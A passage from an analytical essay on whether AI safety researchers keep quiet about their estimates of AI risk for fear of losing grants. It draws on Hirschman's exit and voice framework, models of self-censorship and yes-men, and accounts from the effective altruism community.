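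How likely AI is to kill large numbers of people is about as public as a question can be, so we should expect some researchers to speak even at a considerable loss. The motive is probably stronger for dissenters with high estimates of the risk. A researcher who expects a catastrophe within ten years may not care much about her next grant. One who thinks the danger is exaggerated may dislike seeing talent and money go to the wrong problem, but she does not believe that lives depend on her speaking this year. The same penalty for speaking would therefore silence more low-estimate dissenters than high-estimate ones. But Hirschman also thought that people's taste for public action was far less stable than their taste for apples over pears and tended to arrive in bursts, so his point about motive does not imply a steady supply of people brave enough to speak.

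Hirschman also thought voice was especially useful when people want a service before anyone knows how to provide it. His example was day care for small children, where parents could not easily judge quality and providers were still learning what it was. A provider learns almost nothing when a parent silently removes a child, but can improve if the parent explains what went wrong. AI safety is similar, because nobody has shown how to make a very capable system safe and funders are learning along with researchers. If grantees keep their disagreements to themselves, their funder misses a good deal of what it could learn from them.

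### The puzzle of the quiet grantee

AI safety researchers seem to have many of the reasons Hirschman gives for speaking up. They have few other funders, they care about a public question, and their funder needs information. His argument that voice is what remains when people cannot exit predicts that these researchers would often voice disagreement. Yet reports from inside the field describe researchers who keep quiet because they fear losing their funding. If those reports are accurate, some part of his analysis of customers does not apply to grantees.

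The most obvious difference is that a shipper pays the railway, while a researcher receives money from the funder. In Hirschman's terms, the funder is closer to the customer. It buys research, and when it dislikes the results it can advise the grantee (voice) or stop paying (exit). The funder can leave more easily than the grantee can. Hirschman's customers had some power because the firm needed their money, but a grantee has no such power.

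A funder also loses little when one grantee leaves, because it can give the money to someone else and usually has more applicants than grants. But a railway also loses little when a shipper leaves if the treasury covers its losses, so this alone would not make grantees less likely to complain than Nigerian shippers.

The power to punish matters more. A railway would find it hard to penalise a shipper for complaining, because it carries goods for anyone who pays and its clerks do not know who wrote to the newspapers. A funder chooses its grantees individually, knows their names and reads their work. It can turn down a renewal without explanation, and the applicant may never learn whether her opinions affected the decision. Even if the funder has no wish to punish anyone, the researcher does not know that when she decides whether to speak.

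A researcher deciding whether to speak can leave, stay and speak, or stay and keep quiet. Hirschman tended to write as if discontented people choose between exit and voice, and the political scientist Brian Barry objected that they can also stay and say nothing, according to Schoppa. That third choice resolves the puzzle. A researcher keeps quiet when the funding she expects to lose by speaking, (p − q) × G, exceeds B, what she hopes to gain. G, the value of the grant beyond her best alternative, rises when alternatives become scarcer. The railway can't penalise a complaint, so for a shipper p − q is zero and G doesn't affect the comparison.

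| Choice | What scarcer alternatives do for a shipper | What they do for a grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | Make it less attractive | Make it less attractive |
| Stay and speak | No change | Make it less attractive, because a lost grant is harder to replace |
| Stay and keep quiet | No change | No change |

Suppose voicing disagreement is worth $5,000 to a researcher, but she expects it to lower her chance of a grant by 10 percentage points. If the grant is worth $10,000 more than her next best option, she expects to lose $1,000, so she speaks. If it is worth $100,000 more, she expects to lose $10,000, so she keeps quiet, even though the funder's attitude is the same.

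Hirschman's residual argument is that voice increases when fewer people can leave. It assumes that the share of remaining people who complain stays constant, which is reasonable for a railway but unsafe for a funder. Across a whole field, scarcer alternatives can reduce the total number of complaints. If 60 of 100 discontented people leave and a quarter of the remaining 40 complain, there are 10 complaints. If scarcer alternatives keep 80 in place but only a tenth of them dare to speak, there are 8.

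Suppressing dissent also costs a state more than it would cost a funder. Hirschman proposed, with some reservations, that a state can control only two of exit, voice and the amount of repression. If it blocks exit and silences its critics, it will need a large police force, as Stalin's Soviet Union did. Rulers who don't want to pay for that have to tolerate some dissent or let people leave. A funder who wanted silence would have no comparable expense, since declining to renew a grant saves money. The harm to the funder would come later and be harder to see, in the form of worse information and distrust from outsiders who suspect that its grantees are not speaking freely.

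Another of Hirschman's additions concerns voice that outsiders never hear. When a firm buys a specialised part from one of a few possible suppliers, the two often spend time and money learning to work together. Both lose that investment if they separate, so they have good reason to talk through their quarrels. A funder and a large grantee are in a similar position after a long investigation and several years of work. The grantee may tell her programme officer frankly that she thinks the funder's view of AI risk is wrong. This is voice in Hirschman's sense, and the funder benefits from it, but public estimates of risk will not reflect her disagreement unless she publishes it.

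### What formal models add

Political scientists have since turned the framework into mathematical models. William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published the most prominent one, a game between a citizen and a government, in 2017. As Schoppa describes it, the game begins when the government takes something from the citizen, for example by raising her taxes. She can leave, complain or put up with it. If she complains, the government decides whether to give back what it took.

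The logic fits in a few symbols. Let t be the value of what the government took, x the cost to the citizen of leaving, c the cost of complaining, and L the loss to the government if she leaves. She would carry out a threat to leave only if leaving costs less than putting up with the loss, so x must be less than t. The government gives way only if it believes the threat and would lose more by her departure than by paying her back, so L must be greater than t. She bothers to complain only if that is cheaper than simply going, so c must be less than x. Complaining therefore pays only when

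c < x < t and L > t.

Suppose the government takes 10 from a citizen. Complaining costs her 2, leaving would cost her 6, and the government would lose 15 if she left. She complains, the government believes she will otherwise leave, and it returns her money. If leaving would instead cost her 12, more than the government took, the government knows she will stay and would ignore her complaint, so she says nothing. If leaving costs her 6 but the government would lose only 5, it keeps the money and lets her go. In this model, voice works only when the target depends on the speaker and the speaker can credibly threaten to leave.

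Someone in a strong enough position may not need to speak. The paper's example is the Wallenberg family, who controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments, even those dominated by Social Democrats, kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could move its money abroad. Silence can therefore be a sign of power as well as weakness, so a researcher who stays quiet is not necessarily afraid.

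Few grantees can easily leave a funder that would mind losing them. A newcomer with a $20,000 grant may be able to find the same amount elsewhere, but her funder would hardly notice if she left. An organisation that receives tens of millions of dollars a year may matter a great deal to a funder with ambitious spending plans, but it has almost nowhere else to go. Researchers with rare skills and an offer from an AI company or a university are best placed, because the funder wants them and they can leave.

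The model explains why grantees have little leverage over a funder, but it is less good at explaining why they would hide an opinion. Lack of leverage makes voice ineffective only if its purpose is to change the funder's conduct. A researcher who publishes her estimate of AI risk may want nothing from the funder. Her audience could be the government or other scientists, who can listen to her whether or not the funder gives way. Her reason to keep quiet would be fear of a penalty for disagreeing publicly, which this version of the game leaves out.

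Schoppa also objects that the model assumes the government already knows how its policies affect people, so it can learn nothing from a complaint except whether the speaker might leave. The model also assumes that what one side gains the other loses, and that people with a common grievance have already organised themselves. In practice, rulers often do not know how far they can go. Even a government that wants only to collect as much tax as possible benefits from hearing that farmers are about to eat their seed corn. Ahmed and Stasavage found that rulers of farming societies were more likely to set up councils where they had trouble judging how much tax the land could bear. A funder that wants its grants to reduce AI risk has more in common with its grantees than a king had with his peasants, so it should be more willing to listen.

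Having no way out can also help people organise. Each person hesitates to protest because she will suffer if too few others join in. A sudden harm to everyone can change whether people expect others to join. Schoppa takes an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. Nobody can do without water or find a cheaper supplier, so a few protesters may quickly become a crowd. Long-standing personal ties also help people organise, and they develop where people rarely leave.

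Combining these forces, Schoppa expects organisations to respond to discontent when leaving is very easy or impossible, and to respond least in between. In that middle range, leaving is too hard for most people to threaten it, but enough of them can leave, or hope to, that they never organise, so they stay and say nothing. He derived his curves from reasoning, not measurements, and calls for experiments and observational studies to test them.

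AI safety appears to lie in this middle region. Most grantees could not easily replace their main funder, but many can imagine getting a smaller grant elsewhere or a job at a company. Grantees also lose funding one at a time, and a single refused renewal gives nobody else a reason to act. If a funder announced that it was dropping a whole line of research, dozens of people would have the same complaint at once and might well protest together. The field's close personal ties could help researchers organise, but they also let news of a quarrel spread among funders.

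### Leaving a funder, a field or a belief

Researchers can avoid an uncomfortable disagreement by leaving their funder, leaving the field or giving up the belief. Each choice has a different effect on what the public hears.

Leaving a funder is exit in the ordinary sense. A researcher who finds another source of money can keep working on AI safety and publish the estimate her old funder disliked, so the disagreement stays in the field. Taking a safety job at an AI company is another way to leave a funder, but it may replace one reason for silence with another, because an employer can restrict what its staff publish. Moving to a new funder also achieves less than it seems to if that funder shares the old one's views or consults the old one about applicants.

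A skilled machine-learning researcher can often leave the field for other work without losing income, so she may be much less trapped than a list of AI safety funders would suggest. Dissenters with low risk estimates probably leave more often, because someone who thinks the danger is small has less reason to spend her career on it. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom half put the risk at 2% and half at 20%. The average estimate is 11%. If 30 of the people at 2% find other careers, the average among those who remain is about 15%. This rise comes from selection and not from a chilling effect, since nobody has hidden or changed an opinion. For the funder, the result still resembles the departure of the angry shippers, because the people with the strongest objections are no longer there to make them.

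Hirschman pointed out that parents who take their children out of a bad state school still have to live in a society that the school helps to educate. Similarly, a researcher who leaves AI safety still lives with the risk, if it is real, and with the policies that other people adopt because of it. She may therefore still care about the field's estimates, and she no longer has a grant to lose by criticising them. Former grantees should be among the freest critics, but they lose touch with current research, and their old colleagues may stop reading them.

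Giving up a belief is exit only in a loose sense, because the disagreement ends but the relationship with the funder continues. People change their minds for good reasons, as Alexander Berger says he did when he became less sceptical about AI risk. They can also come to believe what is convenient, especially when the evidence is thin and most of their colleagues already agree. The two look alike from the outside. Even in an anonymous survey, a researcher who has persuaded herself that the funder was right will truthfully say that she is not holding anything back.

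### When scarce exit yields voice and when it yields silence

A shortage of other funders should make researchers speak up more if the funder cannot single out a speaker, or if they trust it not to. They need to trust the individual staff who decide on grants, since a promise from the chief executive will do little to reassure a researcher who thinks her programme officer will quietly mark her down. A grantee who fears no penalty is like the shipper without lorries, and Hirschman's argument that voice grows as exit becomes scarcer applies to her almost unchanged.

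People can still use voice despite a real penalty if many of them have the same complaint at once. A funder can easily drop one critic, but dropping 50 would leave it short of competent people to fund. This makes disputes about a funder's general policy more likely to become public than disputes about one person's grant. An unusual estimate of AI risk is a poor basis for a group protest, because dissenters who think the prevailing estimates are too high would ask for the opposite of what those who think they are too low would ask for.

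A researcher will probably stay silent when she depends heavily on a grant, must renew it soon, is easy to replace and is alone in disagreeing. When the grant matters that much to her, even a slight suspicion that the funder would punish her is enough to keep her quiet.

Given these conditions, the most outspoken dissenters should be academics with permanent salaries, people several employers want, former grantees, and researchers who believe disaster is close enough to make their own careers unimportant. The least outspoken should be junior researchers on short grants who think the danger is overstated but still find the work worthwhile. If junior grantees publish low estimates of the risk as readily as academics who hold the same views, either the grantees do not expect a penalty or they value speaking more than the grant.

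## How disagreement can cost a researcher funding

Disagreement about AI risk can cost a researcher funding even when the funder doesn't want to silence anyone. The funder may refuse her a grant in retaliation for speaking, but it may also sincerely infer from her unusual view that she is probably a poor researcher. It may also select applicants who already agree with it, so that dissenters rarely get grants. Researchers who anticipate this may keep quiet, which is known as the chilling effect. A promise not to retaliate might ease some of their fear, but it wouldn't stop the funder from inferring that dissenters are poor researchers or from selecting applicants who agree with it.

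### What outsiders would see

Suppose a researcher who tests AI models for deception publishes an essay putting the risk of extinction below 1%, and her funder then declines to renew her grant. If this is retaliation for going public, she would have kept the grant had she told her programme officer the same thing in private. Outsiders would see that she was refused soon after a public statement, despite good work, but a single case proves little. Stronger evidence would be that outspoken dissenters lost grants more often than equally good colleagues who had voiced the same views only in private.

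If the funder instead treats her disagreement as evidence about her ability, disagreeing in private hurts her chances of funding as much as disagreeing in public, because the funder learns the same thing about her either way. Newcomers should lose more than established researchers, whose earlier work is much stronger evidence of their ability than one opinion. The staff would sincerely say that they turned her down for quality. Outsiders who see only that dissenters get fewer grants could easily mistake this for retaliation.

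If a funder selected researchers who already agreed with it, most of the disagreement would be among rejected applicants and people who never applied. Some selection of this kind is hard to object to, since a funder that wants to reduce AI risk will prefer projects that assume there is a risk worth reducing.

Self-censorship leaves the least evidence, because a funder cannot turn researchers down for disagreement they never voice. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models an authority, such as a government or a company, that chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. Each person weighs their desire to speak against the punishment they expect. If the authority tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and credibly threatens a harsh enough punishment, everyone keeps quiet and it never has to punish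 anyone. A funder's record of never punishing dissent therefore doesn't show whether researchers have nothing to fear or are too afraid to speak.

The authority in the model wants less dissent, whereas Coefficient Giving says it wants criticism. But people in the model act on their beliefs about the authority, and the results for individuals still hold when those beliefs are rough estimates.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, has known about this problem since at least 2018. In *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, Levine (2018) wrote that potential grantees often fear that criticism could jeopardise their funding. By default, Open Philanthropy did "not get much pushback", and it worried that people noticed its mistakes but did not want to mention them. Levine was discussing criticism of the funder itself, across all the causes it supported, rather than public estimates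 of AI risk. Still, a grantee who is afraid to criticise her funder privately is unlikely to feel safer doing it in print.

The kind of penalty also affects who keeps quiet. Suppose dissent runs on a scale from 0 to 1, the authority sees every statement, and it imposes the same punishment on anything above its tolerance. In the model of Daymude and colleagues, a person then speaks her mind only if the dissent she wants to express exceeds

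tolerance + (severity ÷ boldness),

where boldness measures how much she cares about saying what she thinks. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a severity half as large as her boldness, the threshold is 0.7. Someone who wants to express 0.5 will say only 0.2, but someone who wants to express 0.9 will say all of it. Losing a whole grant is a penalty of this kind. It would leave the public hearing from researchers with mild doubts and from a few radicals, but not from the people in between. If the punishment instead grows with the offence, and the authority misses some small offences, moderate dissenters may speak freely while the strongest ones tone themselves down.

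### The expected cost of speaking

Let p now be the chance that speaking brings a penalty, q the chance that another funder replaces the lost grant, and V the value of the grant. The expected cost is

p × (1 − q) × V.

The last two factors together make up G, the grant's value beyond the researcher's best alternative.

In a hypothetical case with illustrative numbers, a researcher has a $450,000 grant and a 3% chance of losing it if she voices disagreement. If she has a one in five chance of finding another funder, the expected cost of speaking is 0.03 × 0.8 × $450,000, or $10,800. If she has a four in five chance, the expected cost is 0.03 × 0.2 × $450,000, or $2,700, a quarter as much.

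*Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), a study of self-censorship among economists, cites a 2022 survey that gives a rough comparison for the 3%. In that survey, 4% of US faculty had been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over their research, talks or non-academic publications. This is not the chance of a penalty for one statement, because it counts threats and covers all faculty, including many who had presumably never said anything contentious. The figure for an outspoken dissenter who depends on grants could be well above or well below 3%.

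Other funders may take a lost grant as a bad sign, so q may also fall once she has spoken. If q drops from four in five to one in five, her expected cost rises from $2,700 to $10,800 with no change in p.

The expected cost is $10,800, but the researcher will most likely lose nothing and might lose $450,000. A researcher with savings or a university post can treat that risk as a modest expense, but someone whose rent or visa depends on the grant might give up much more than $10,800 to avoid it.

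Grants often pay several people, so a researcher can also face pressure from colleagues. If the $450,000 supports three researchers equally and q is 0.2, the one who speaks has an expected loss of $3,600. Her two colleagues together have an expected loss of $7,200, two thirds of the total, because of a statement they did not make and may not agree with. Even without prompting from the funder, they can reasonably ask her to wait until the grant is renewed. Rohner and colleagues cite work arguing that the censorship of science often comes from scientists, who act partly to protect themselves and partly out of kindness to their peers.

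A similar concern for colleagues appeared in an earlier dispute over the remote risk that particle colliders might create something that would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on the dispute, speculates that raising such dangers could largely ruin a physicist's standing in such a small community. Francesco Calogero, who criticised one collider's risk assessment in print, thanked several colleagues for their help but did not name them because he did not want to tie them to his views.

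Most of the benefit of speaking up goes to other people. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a well-argued dissent has a 5% chance of improving how Coefficient Giving spends its $157 million a year on technical safety, and that the improvement is worth 1% of that money. The expected benefit is about $78,500, roughly seven times the $10,800 that speaking up might cost her. But her own share is close to nothing, so she will keep quiet unless reputation or a clear conscience is worth more than $10,800 to her.

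Early dissenters also make dissent easier for later ones. Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts its policy in small steps. Whether and how quickly it suppressed dissent depended heavily on how willing people were to withstand punishment early on, because their defiance could deter it from harsher policies. With a funder that never meant to punish anyone, early dissenters provide information instead. Each one who keeps her grant gives the others a reason to lower their estimate of p. If everyone waits for somebody else to dissent first, they never learn that the funder would not have punished them.

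### How an honest funder marks down a dissenter

The inference mechanism is the least intuitive of the four, because the funder does nothing wrong. Suppose the funder is 80% sure that AI risk is high, and that half of all researchers are good and half are poor. A good researcher is right about the risk 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. The funder cannot tell them apart in advance, and all the researchers report their conclusions honestly.

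By the funder's lights, the chance that a good researcher will say the risk is high is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A good researcher says the risk is high if it is high and she judges it correctly, or if it is low and she misjudges it. The chance of this is 0.74. A poor researcher says the risk is high half the time, whatever the truth is. If half of researchers are good, the chance that one who agrees with the funder is good is 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. For a researcher who says the risk is low, it is 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%. A funder that only wants the best researchers will therefore prefer the one who agreed.

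The gap depends on how sure the funder was to begin with:

| Funder's confidence that risk is high | Chance that a researcher who agrees is good | Chance that a researcher who disagrees is good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% |

A funder that is nearly certain about the level of AI risk treats a researcher's disagreement as strong evidence of incompetence, while a funder with no opinion draws no conclusion from the answer. This applies in either direction, so a funder convinced that the risk is low would mark down researchers who say it is high.

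An established researcher loses less by disagreeing. If the funder is already 90% sure from her earlier work that she is good, disagreeing lowers that to 82%, a drop of 8 points compared with 16 for the newcomer.

The funder learns something from a researcher who disagrees with it, but it also lowers its opinion of her, which makes her less likely to get a grant. A researcher of unknown quality is right 70% of the time on average, so when she says the risk is low, the funder's confidence that it is high should fall from 80% to about 63%.

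The funder's inference is sound only if it is right to put an 80% probability on the risk being high. If the risk is low, 64% of the researchers who say so are good, compared with 17% of those who say it is high. The funder would then prefer the worse group and have fewer people who could tell it that it was wrong.

### Slanting reports to please the audience

So far every researcher has reported honestly, but researchers who understand how the funder judges them have a reason not to. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006) modelled this incentive for news in *Media Bias and Reputation*. A reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is will think better of it when its reports match what she already expected. The newspaper wants a reputation for quality, so it slants its reports towards her expectations, even if neither of them cares about politics.

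Bias in this model can leave everyone worse off. In the funding example, if every researcher says that the risk is high, the funder learns nothing about the risk or about which researchers are good. It is still 80% sure that the risk is high and still thinks each researcher has a 50% chance of being good. The good researchers have lost their chance to stand out, with no lasting gain for the bad ones.

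The result depends on the audience having prior expectations, being unsure of the source's quality and having little other evidence about the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when readers get independent evidence, and find that competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce it. Their supporting evidence comes from the news business. Independent evidence is unusually scarce for estimates of AI risk, because nobody can soon check the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 the way readers can check a football result the next morning. The nearest equivalent to competing newspapers would be several researchers with separate sources of income working on the same question, so that if one slants her answer, another may expose it.

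Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found that pay can create a similar incentive inside firms. Robin Hanson's blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can produce a better estimate by working hard. The boss cannot see how hard she works, and nobody will ever learn the true number, so he can reward effort only by paying her more the closer her answer is to his own. This would work if she knew nothing about his estimate, but if she can find out what it is, she is better off doing that than working on the problem.

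For example, a funder might think the chance of some catastrophe is 10%, while a researcher's own work points to 2%. She roughly knows the funder's figure and gives it three quarters of the weight in her report, so she reports 8%. The funder believes she worked independently and takes the 8% as support for its 10%.

This happens when a boss has to judge work subjectively, has to reward effort and cannot keep his opinion entirely secret. All three conditions seem to hold for much AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy described something very similar in 2018. When its staff suggested an activity to grantees, the grantees occasionally came back with a major proposal to do it, even when they knew more than the staff and had good reasons to think it was a bad idea.

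Prendergast also shows that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they may then work less hard. Conformity is wasteful even if workers do not mind risk to their income, and it tends to move decisions towards the top of the organisation. By the same logic, a funder that suspects its grantees of echoing its views has less reason to ask for their judgement, so its own opinion counts for more.

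Economists have disputed how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that firms do not have to choose between effort and honesty, because a well-designed contract can get a worker to provide both. That answers the theoretical claim, but a funder would still have to write such a contract, and ordinary grants pay for a project, not for the accuracy of an opinion. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms relying on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He thinks the real problem lies in government, where no market corrects it. A foundation is closer to government as he describes it, since it earns nothing from being right and can go on spending if it is wrong.

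Hanson raises a different objection, that bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions plain, whereas in the model the boss should hide his until the last possible moment. He conjectures, without data, that they do this because their own bosses will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with him. A programme officer could be in the same position if her grantees began to dispute the case for her programme in front of senior leadership. An AI safety funder also could hardly hide its view that the risk is serious, because that is its public reason for giving the money.

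Competition between applicants can make conformity worse. Nyman and Cummins studied a tournament in which employees use private information to make investment decisions and the firm rewards whoever ranks highest. Rivalry can lead employees to make decisions that agree too closely with preconceived notions. Paying each employee under an individual contract eases the problem. A call for proposals with a fixed budget is close to a tournament, and when most applicants are rejected, an applicant may not want to express an opinion that even one evaluator finds odd.

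### When disagreement helps a researcher

These results change if the funder can check the answer. If it eventually learns that the risk was low, it should raise its belief that a dissenter is a good researcher to 64%, above the 60% it gave to researchers who agreed before anyone knew. A researcher who knows she is good, and whose evidence points to low risk, should put the chance that she is right at 69%, even if she starts from the funder's 80% belief that the risk is high. If she expects the truth to come out before the funder decides on her next grant, honest dissent is her best choice.

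A funder can't wait to find out whether a researcher is right about extinction, but it can check the researcher's argument. Suppose good researchers give sound reasons 90% of the time and poor ones 30% of the time, whichever conclusion they reach. A dissenter with a sound argument then has a 61% chance of being a good researcher, while someone who agrees with the funder for bad reasons has only a 17% chance. Checking arguments therefore moves a careful dissenter ahead of a careless supporter. The dissenter still pays some penalty, because a supporter with an equally sound argument would have an 82% chance of being good. Only a funder that judged ability perfectly, or ignored the conclusion, would treat the two alike.

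A funder can partly check its opinion of people against their shorter-term forecasts. Alexander Berger did this when he admitted that colleagues who expected human-level AI soon had predicted better than he had. That revision helped people with high estimates, but the same process would help those with low estimates if progress stalled for several years.

A funder may also value being surprised. In the example, a researcher who agrees raises the funder's confidence from 80% to about 90%, while one who disagrees lowers it to 63%, a larger change. A funder that paid for changes of mind, as some prizes do, would pay the dissenter more, but it would also tempt people to invent disagreements.

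Disagreeing can also be a way to show off. *Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu, 2003) considers a person who alone knows how accurate her information is, and who may defy an instruction to convince others that it is good. This could make dissent too common, as people of modest ability disagree in order to seem independent-minded. The idea is plausible, so a funder cannot assume that its critics are sincere either.

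*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) goes furthest in reversing the yes-man result. A judge has to choose between an expert, who knows the truth, and a quack, who knows nothing, and both want to be chosen. Her own rough information lets her rule out some claims. Suppose the truth lies between −1 and 1, and her information points to 0.3 but could be off by up to 0.5. She can then reject any claim below −0.2 or above 0.8. If she can reject only one speaker's claim, the other speaker is the expert. If one says 0.1 and the other 0.7, she can reject neither, and in the equilibrium that serves her best she picks the speaker who said 0.7, the more extreme claim.

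This rule works because a quack's safest guess is near the middle, where the judge is least likely to catch him. Favouring the extreme claim in a tie takes that advantage away, so the expert can safely tell the truth. If the judge tossed a coin instead, the expert would again have an incentive to say what the judge expects. The result also holds when the expert is merely better informed than the quack.

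For a funder, this would mean choosing the less expected of two estimates when it cannot fault either. That would be hard for a programme officer, who has to defend the choice to her superiors. Hörner and Onuchic also assume that one of the two speakers is better informed and that both know which one, whereas researchers who disagree about AI risk often each believe they are the expert. Still, Hörner and Onuchic show that competition for a funder's approval need not produce conformity. The outcome depends on what the funder does when two applicants look equally credible.

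### Why honest agreement looks like silence

A researcher may side with her funder against her own evidence and still be honest. Kim and Ryu note that a person has reason to follow an instruction that contradicts her own evidence, because the instruction also contains information. The same reasoning applies to the example of the funder who is 80% confident that the risk is high. Suppose a researcher does not know whether she is a good or poor researcher and regards 80% as a reasonable starting point. If her work then suggests that the risk is low, she should, like the funder, lower her confidence to 63%. She would still think the risk is more likely high than low, so she can truthfully answer "high" when asked which it is.

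Now suppose another researcher is sure that the risk is low but says it is high to protect her grant. Her public statement is identical to the first researcher's. If a hundred researchers like the first one studied the question and 38 found evidence of low risk, all hundred would still say that the risk is high. The public would not hear about those 38 findings, even though none of the researchers was afraid of losing a grant. To recover the findings, someone would have to ask each researcher what her own work showed, leaving aside what others believed.

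Researchers can distinguish fear from honest deference when the penalty for speaking changes but the evidence does not. Rohner and colleagues studied such a change. In early 2025, journalists reported that US agencies were screening research and grant applications for flagged words such as "women" and "climate crisis". The list contained no new evidence about gender, race or the environment, so if economists wrote less about those subjects, better evidence was not the reason.

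The study covers 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 and compares US universities that rely heavily on federal research money with those that rely on it less. After the list appeared, papers from the more dependent universities became 2.7 percentage points less likely, relative to the others, to use a flagged word about gender, race or the environment in their abstracts. This drop is substantial because about 11% of all papers in the sample used such a word, though some of the study's other measures show a weaker effect or none.

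Fewer than a fifth of the US papers acknowledge federal funding, and the result is similar without them, so Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains the drop better than cancelled grants do. The share of a university's research money that came from the government predicted the drop, but the dollar amount did not. This supports the view that dependence on a funder, rather than the funder's size, makes disagreement risky.

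The study also hints at pressure from colleagues. The same author wrote less about the flagged subjects when at least half of a paper's authors worked at dependent universities. Whether her own university was dependent made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance. Authors choose their co-authors, so this does not prove that co-authors asked each other to be careful. More surprisingly, senior economists cut back about as much as junior ones. If AI safety is similar, a secure post may protect outspokenness less than Hirschman's framework suggests, perhaps because senior people are responsible for others' salaries.

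The size of the effect does not carry over to AI safety, because a government that had reportedly cancelled or suspended almost 2,000 grants from a single agency by January 2026 is far more frightening than a foundation that asks its grantees for criticism. The method might carry over, but it would require a moment when a funder's attitude to dissent visibly changed while the evidence about AI risk stayed the same, and that evidence rarely stays the same for long.

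## Reports of fear among researchers

Most public testimony about fear of funders comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. Many AI safety researchers belong to it or work alongside people who do, and Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. Its members argue on a public forum, some under pseudonyms. Since 2021, several have written there that they could lose their funding for criticism, while others have replied that they criticise freely and have not been harmed.

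Writers on both sides mix their own experiences with friends' accounts and guesses. A researcher who describes a conversation with a worried colleague provides good evidence that the colleague was worried, but she knows no more than the colleague does about how the funder would have reacted. It also matters what people were afraid to criticise. Very few of the reports concern the size of AI risk, and someone who would never criticise a funder's grants might still be willing to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 1%.

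### Criticism of the field's leading ideas

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave the best-known account of such fear in 2021, when they released *Democratising Risk*. In the paper, they criticised research on existential risks, threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They argued that the research lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied on a "techno-utopian" approach, which measures the stakes by the vast number of technologically advanced beings who might one day live.

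Cremer wrote that the released text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were likely to disagree. Many reviewers argued about the content and improved it. Others accused the two of bad intentions, and some, often senior scholars, tried to stop the paper's publication. They said in private that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Afterwards people thanked them privately, and some who agreed with the arguments asked not to be named.

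Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were warranted. Their account is therefore first-hand evidence that colleagues pressured them, but its evidence about funders is second-hand, and it describes no funder making a threat. Part of the dispute was about whether funders would turn against the institutions where the two worked, which would also have threatened their colleagues' funding.

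Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that it pained him to read this, and he offered to fund or otherwise support in-depth criticism of effective altruism. Evan Gaensbauer (2022), in *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism Is Much Worse*, wrote that he was shocked by the surprise of the movement's leaders and biggest grantmakers, but not by the episode itself. If their surprise was genuine, Cremer's colleagues may have been discouraging criticism that no funder had forbidden.

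In early 2023 about ten people, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a much longer complaint, *Doing EA Better*. They stayed anonymous because they thought public criticism would endanger their careers and their chances of getting funding again. Most either had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding.

*Doing EA Better* says that effective altruists welcome shallow critiques and resist deep ones. A shallow critique adjusts something within the accepted framework, for example by proposing to rate a project 12% higher. A deep critique suggests that a fundamental practice is wrong, attacks prominent people, or comes from a different kind of politics, and it often sounds like the work of an outsider. According to *Doing EA Better*, people who make deep critiques get a reputation for poor reasoning, so some have learned to play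 dumb and phrase their objections as innocent questions.

An unusual estimate of AI risk can be a shallow critique or a deep one. A researcher who says 8% when her colleagues say 10% is making a shallow critique. If she says 0.1% and adds that most of the money should go elsewhere, she is making a deep one. The same is true of high estimates. Someone who says 30% may only strengthen the case for the existing grants, but someone who says that technical research cannot succeed in time, and that only a halt to AI development would help, is telling most grantees that their work is useless. If *Doing EA Better* is right, the reaction to an estimate should depend more on what it implies about other people's work than on how far it is from the usual number.

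The evidence for the claim about deep critiques is uneven. The ten say they repeatedly saw grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the people doing it were not "value-aligned", a term they take to mean loyalty to a whole package of philosophical and political views. They had also heard of superiors who softly censored staff for criticising prominent figures, and they cite Cremer and Kemp's case. The rest is inference. Because funders supported few deep critiques and grantmakers had similar backgrounds, the ten concluded that an unorthodox application would fail and that other funders would hear about it. But funders might also support few deep critiques because few people propose them, or because the proposals are weak. The ten accept that prominent funders were sincere when they said they valued pluralism, and they do not list a lost grant of their own among their reasons for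 distrusting that promise.

One reader of *Doing EA Better* asked for one good, deep critique that the movement had failed to take seriously. The best candidate was an entry to a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. It warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The writer used a pseudonym because they feared damage to their career, and the entry won nothing. The warning was good, though failing to win a prize is weak evidence that the writer was penalized for it. Another reader objected that effective altruists might reject anti-capitalist critiques because the critiques are bad, and that *Doing EA Better* had assumed closed-mindedness without arguing for it. That is a fair objection to the general claim that the movement is closed-minded, but it doesn't explain why the contest entry won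 nothing.

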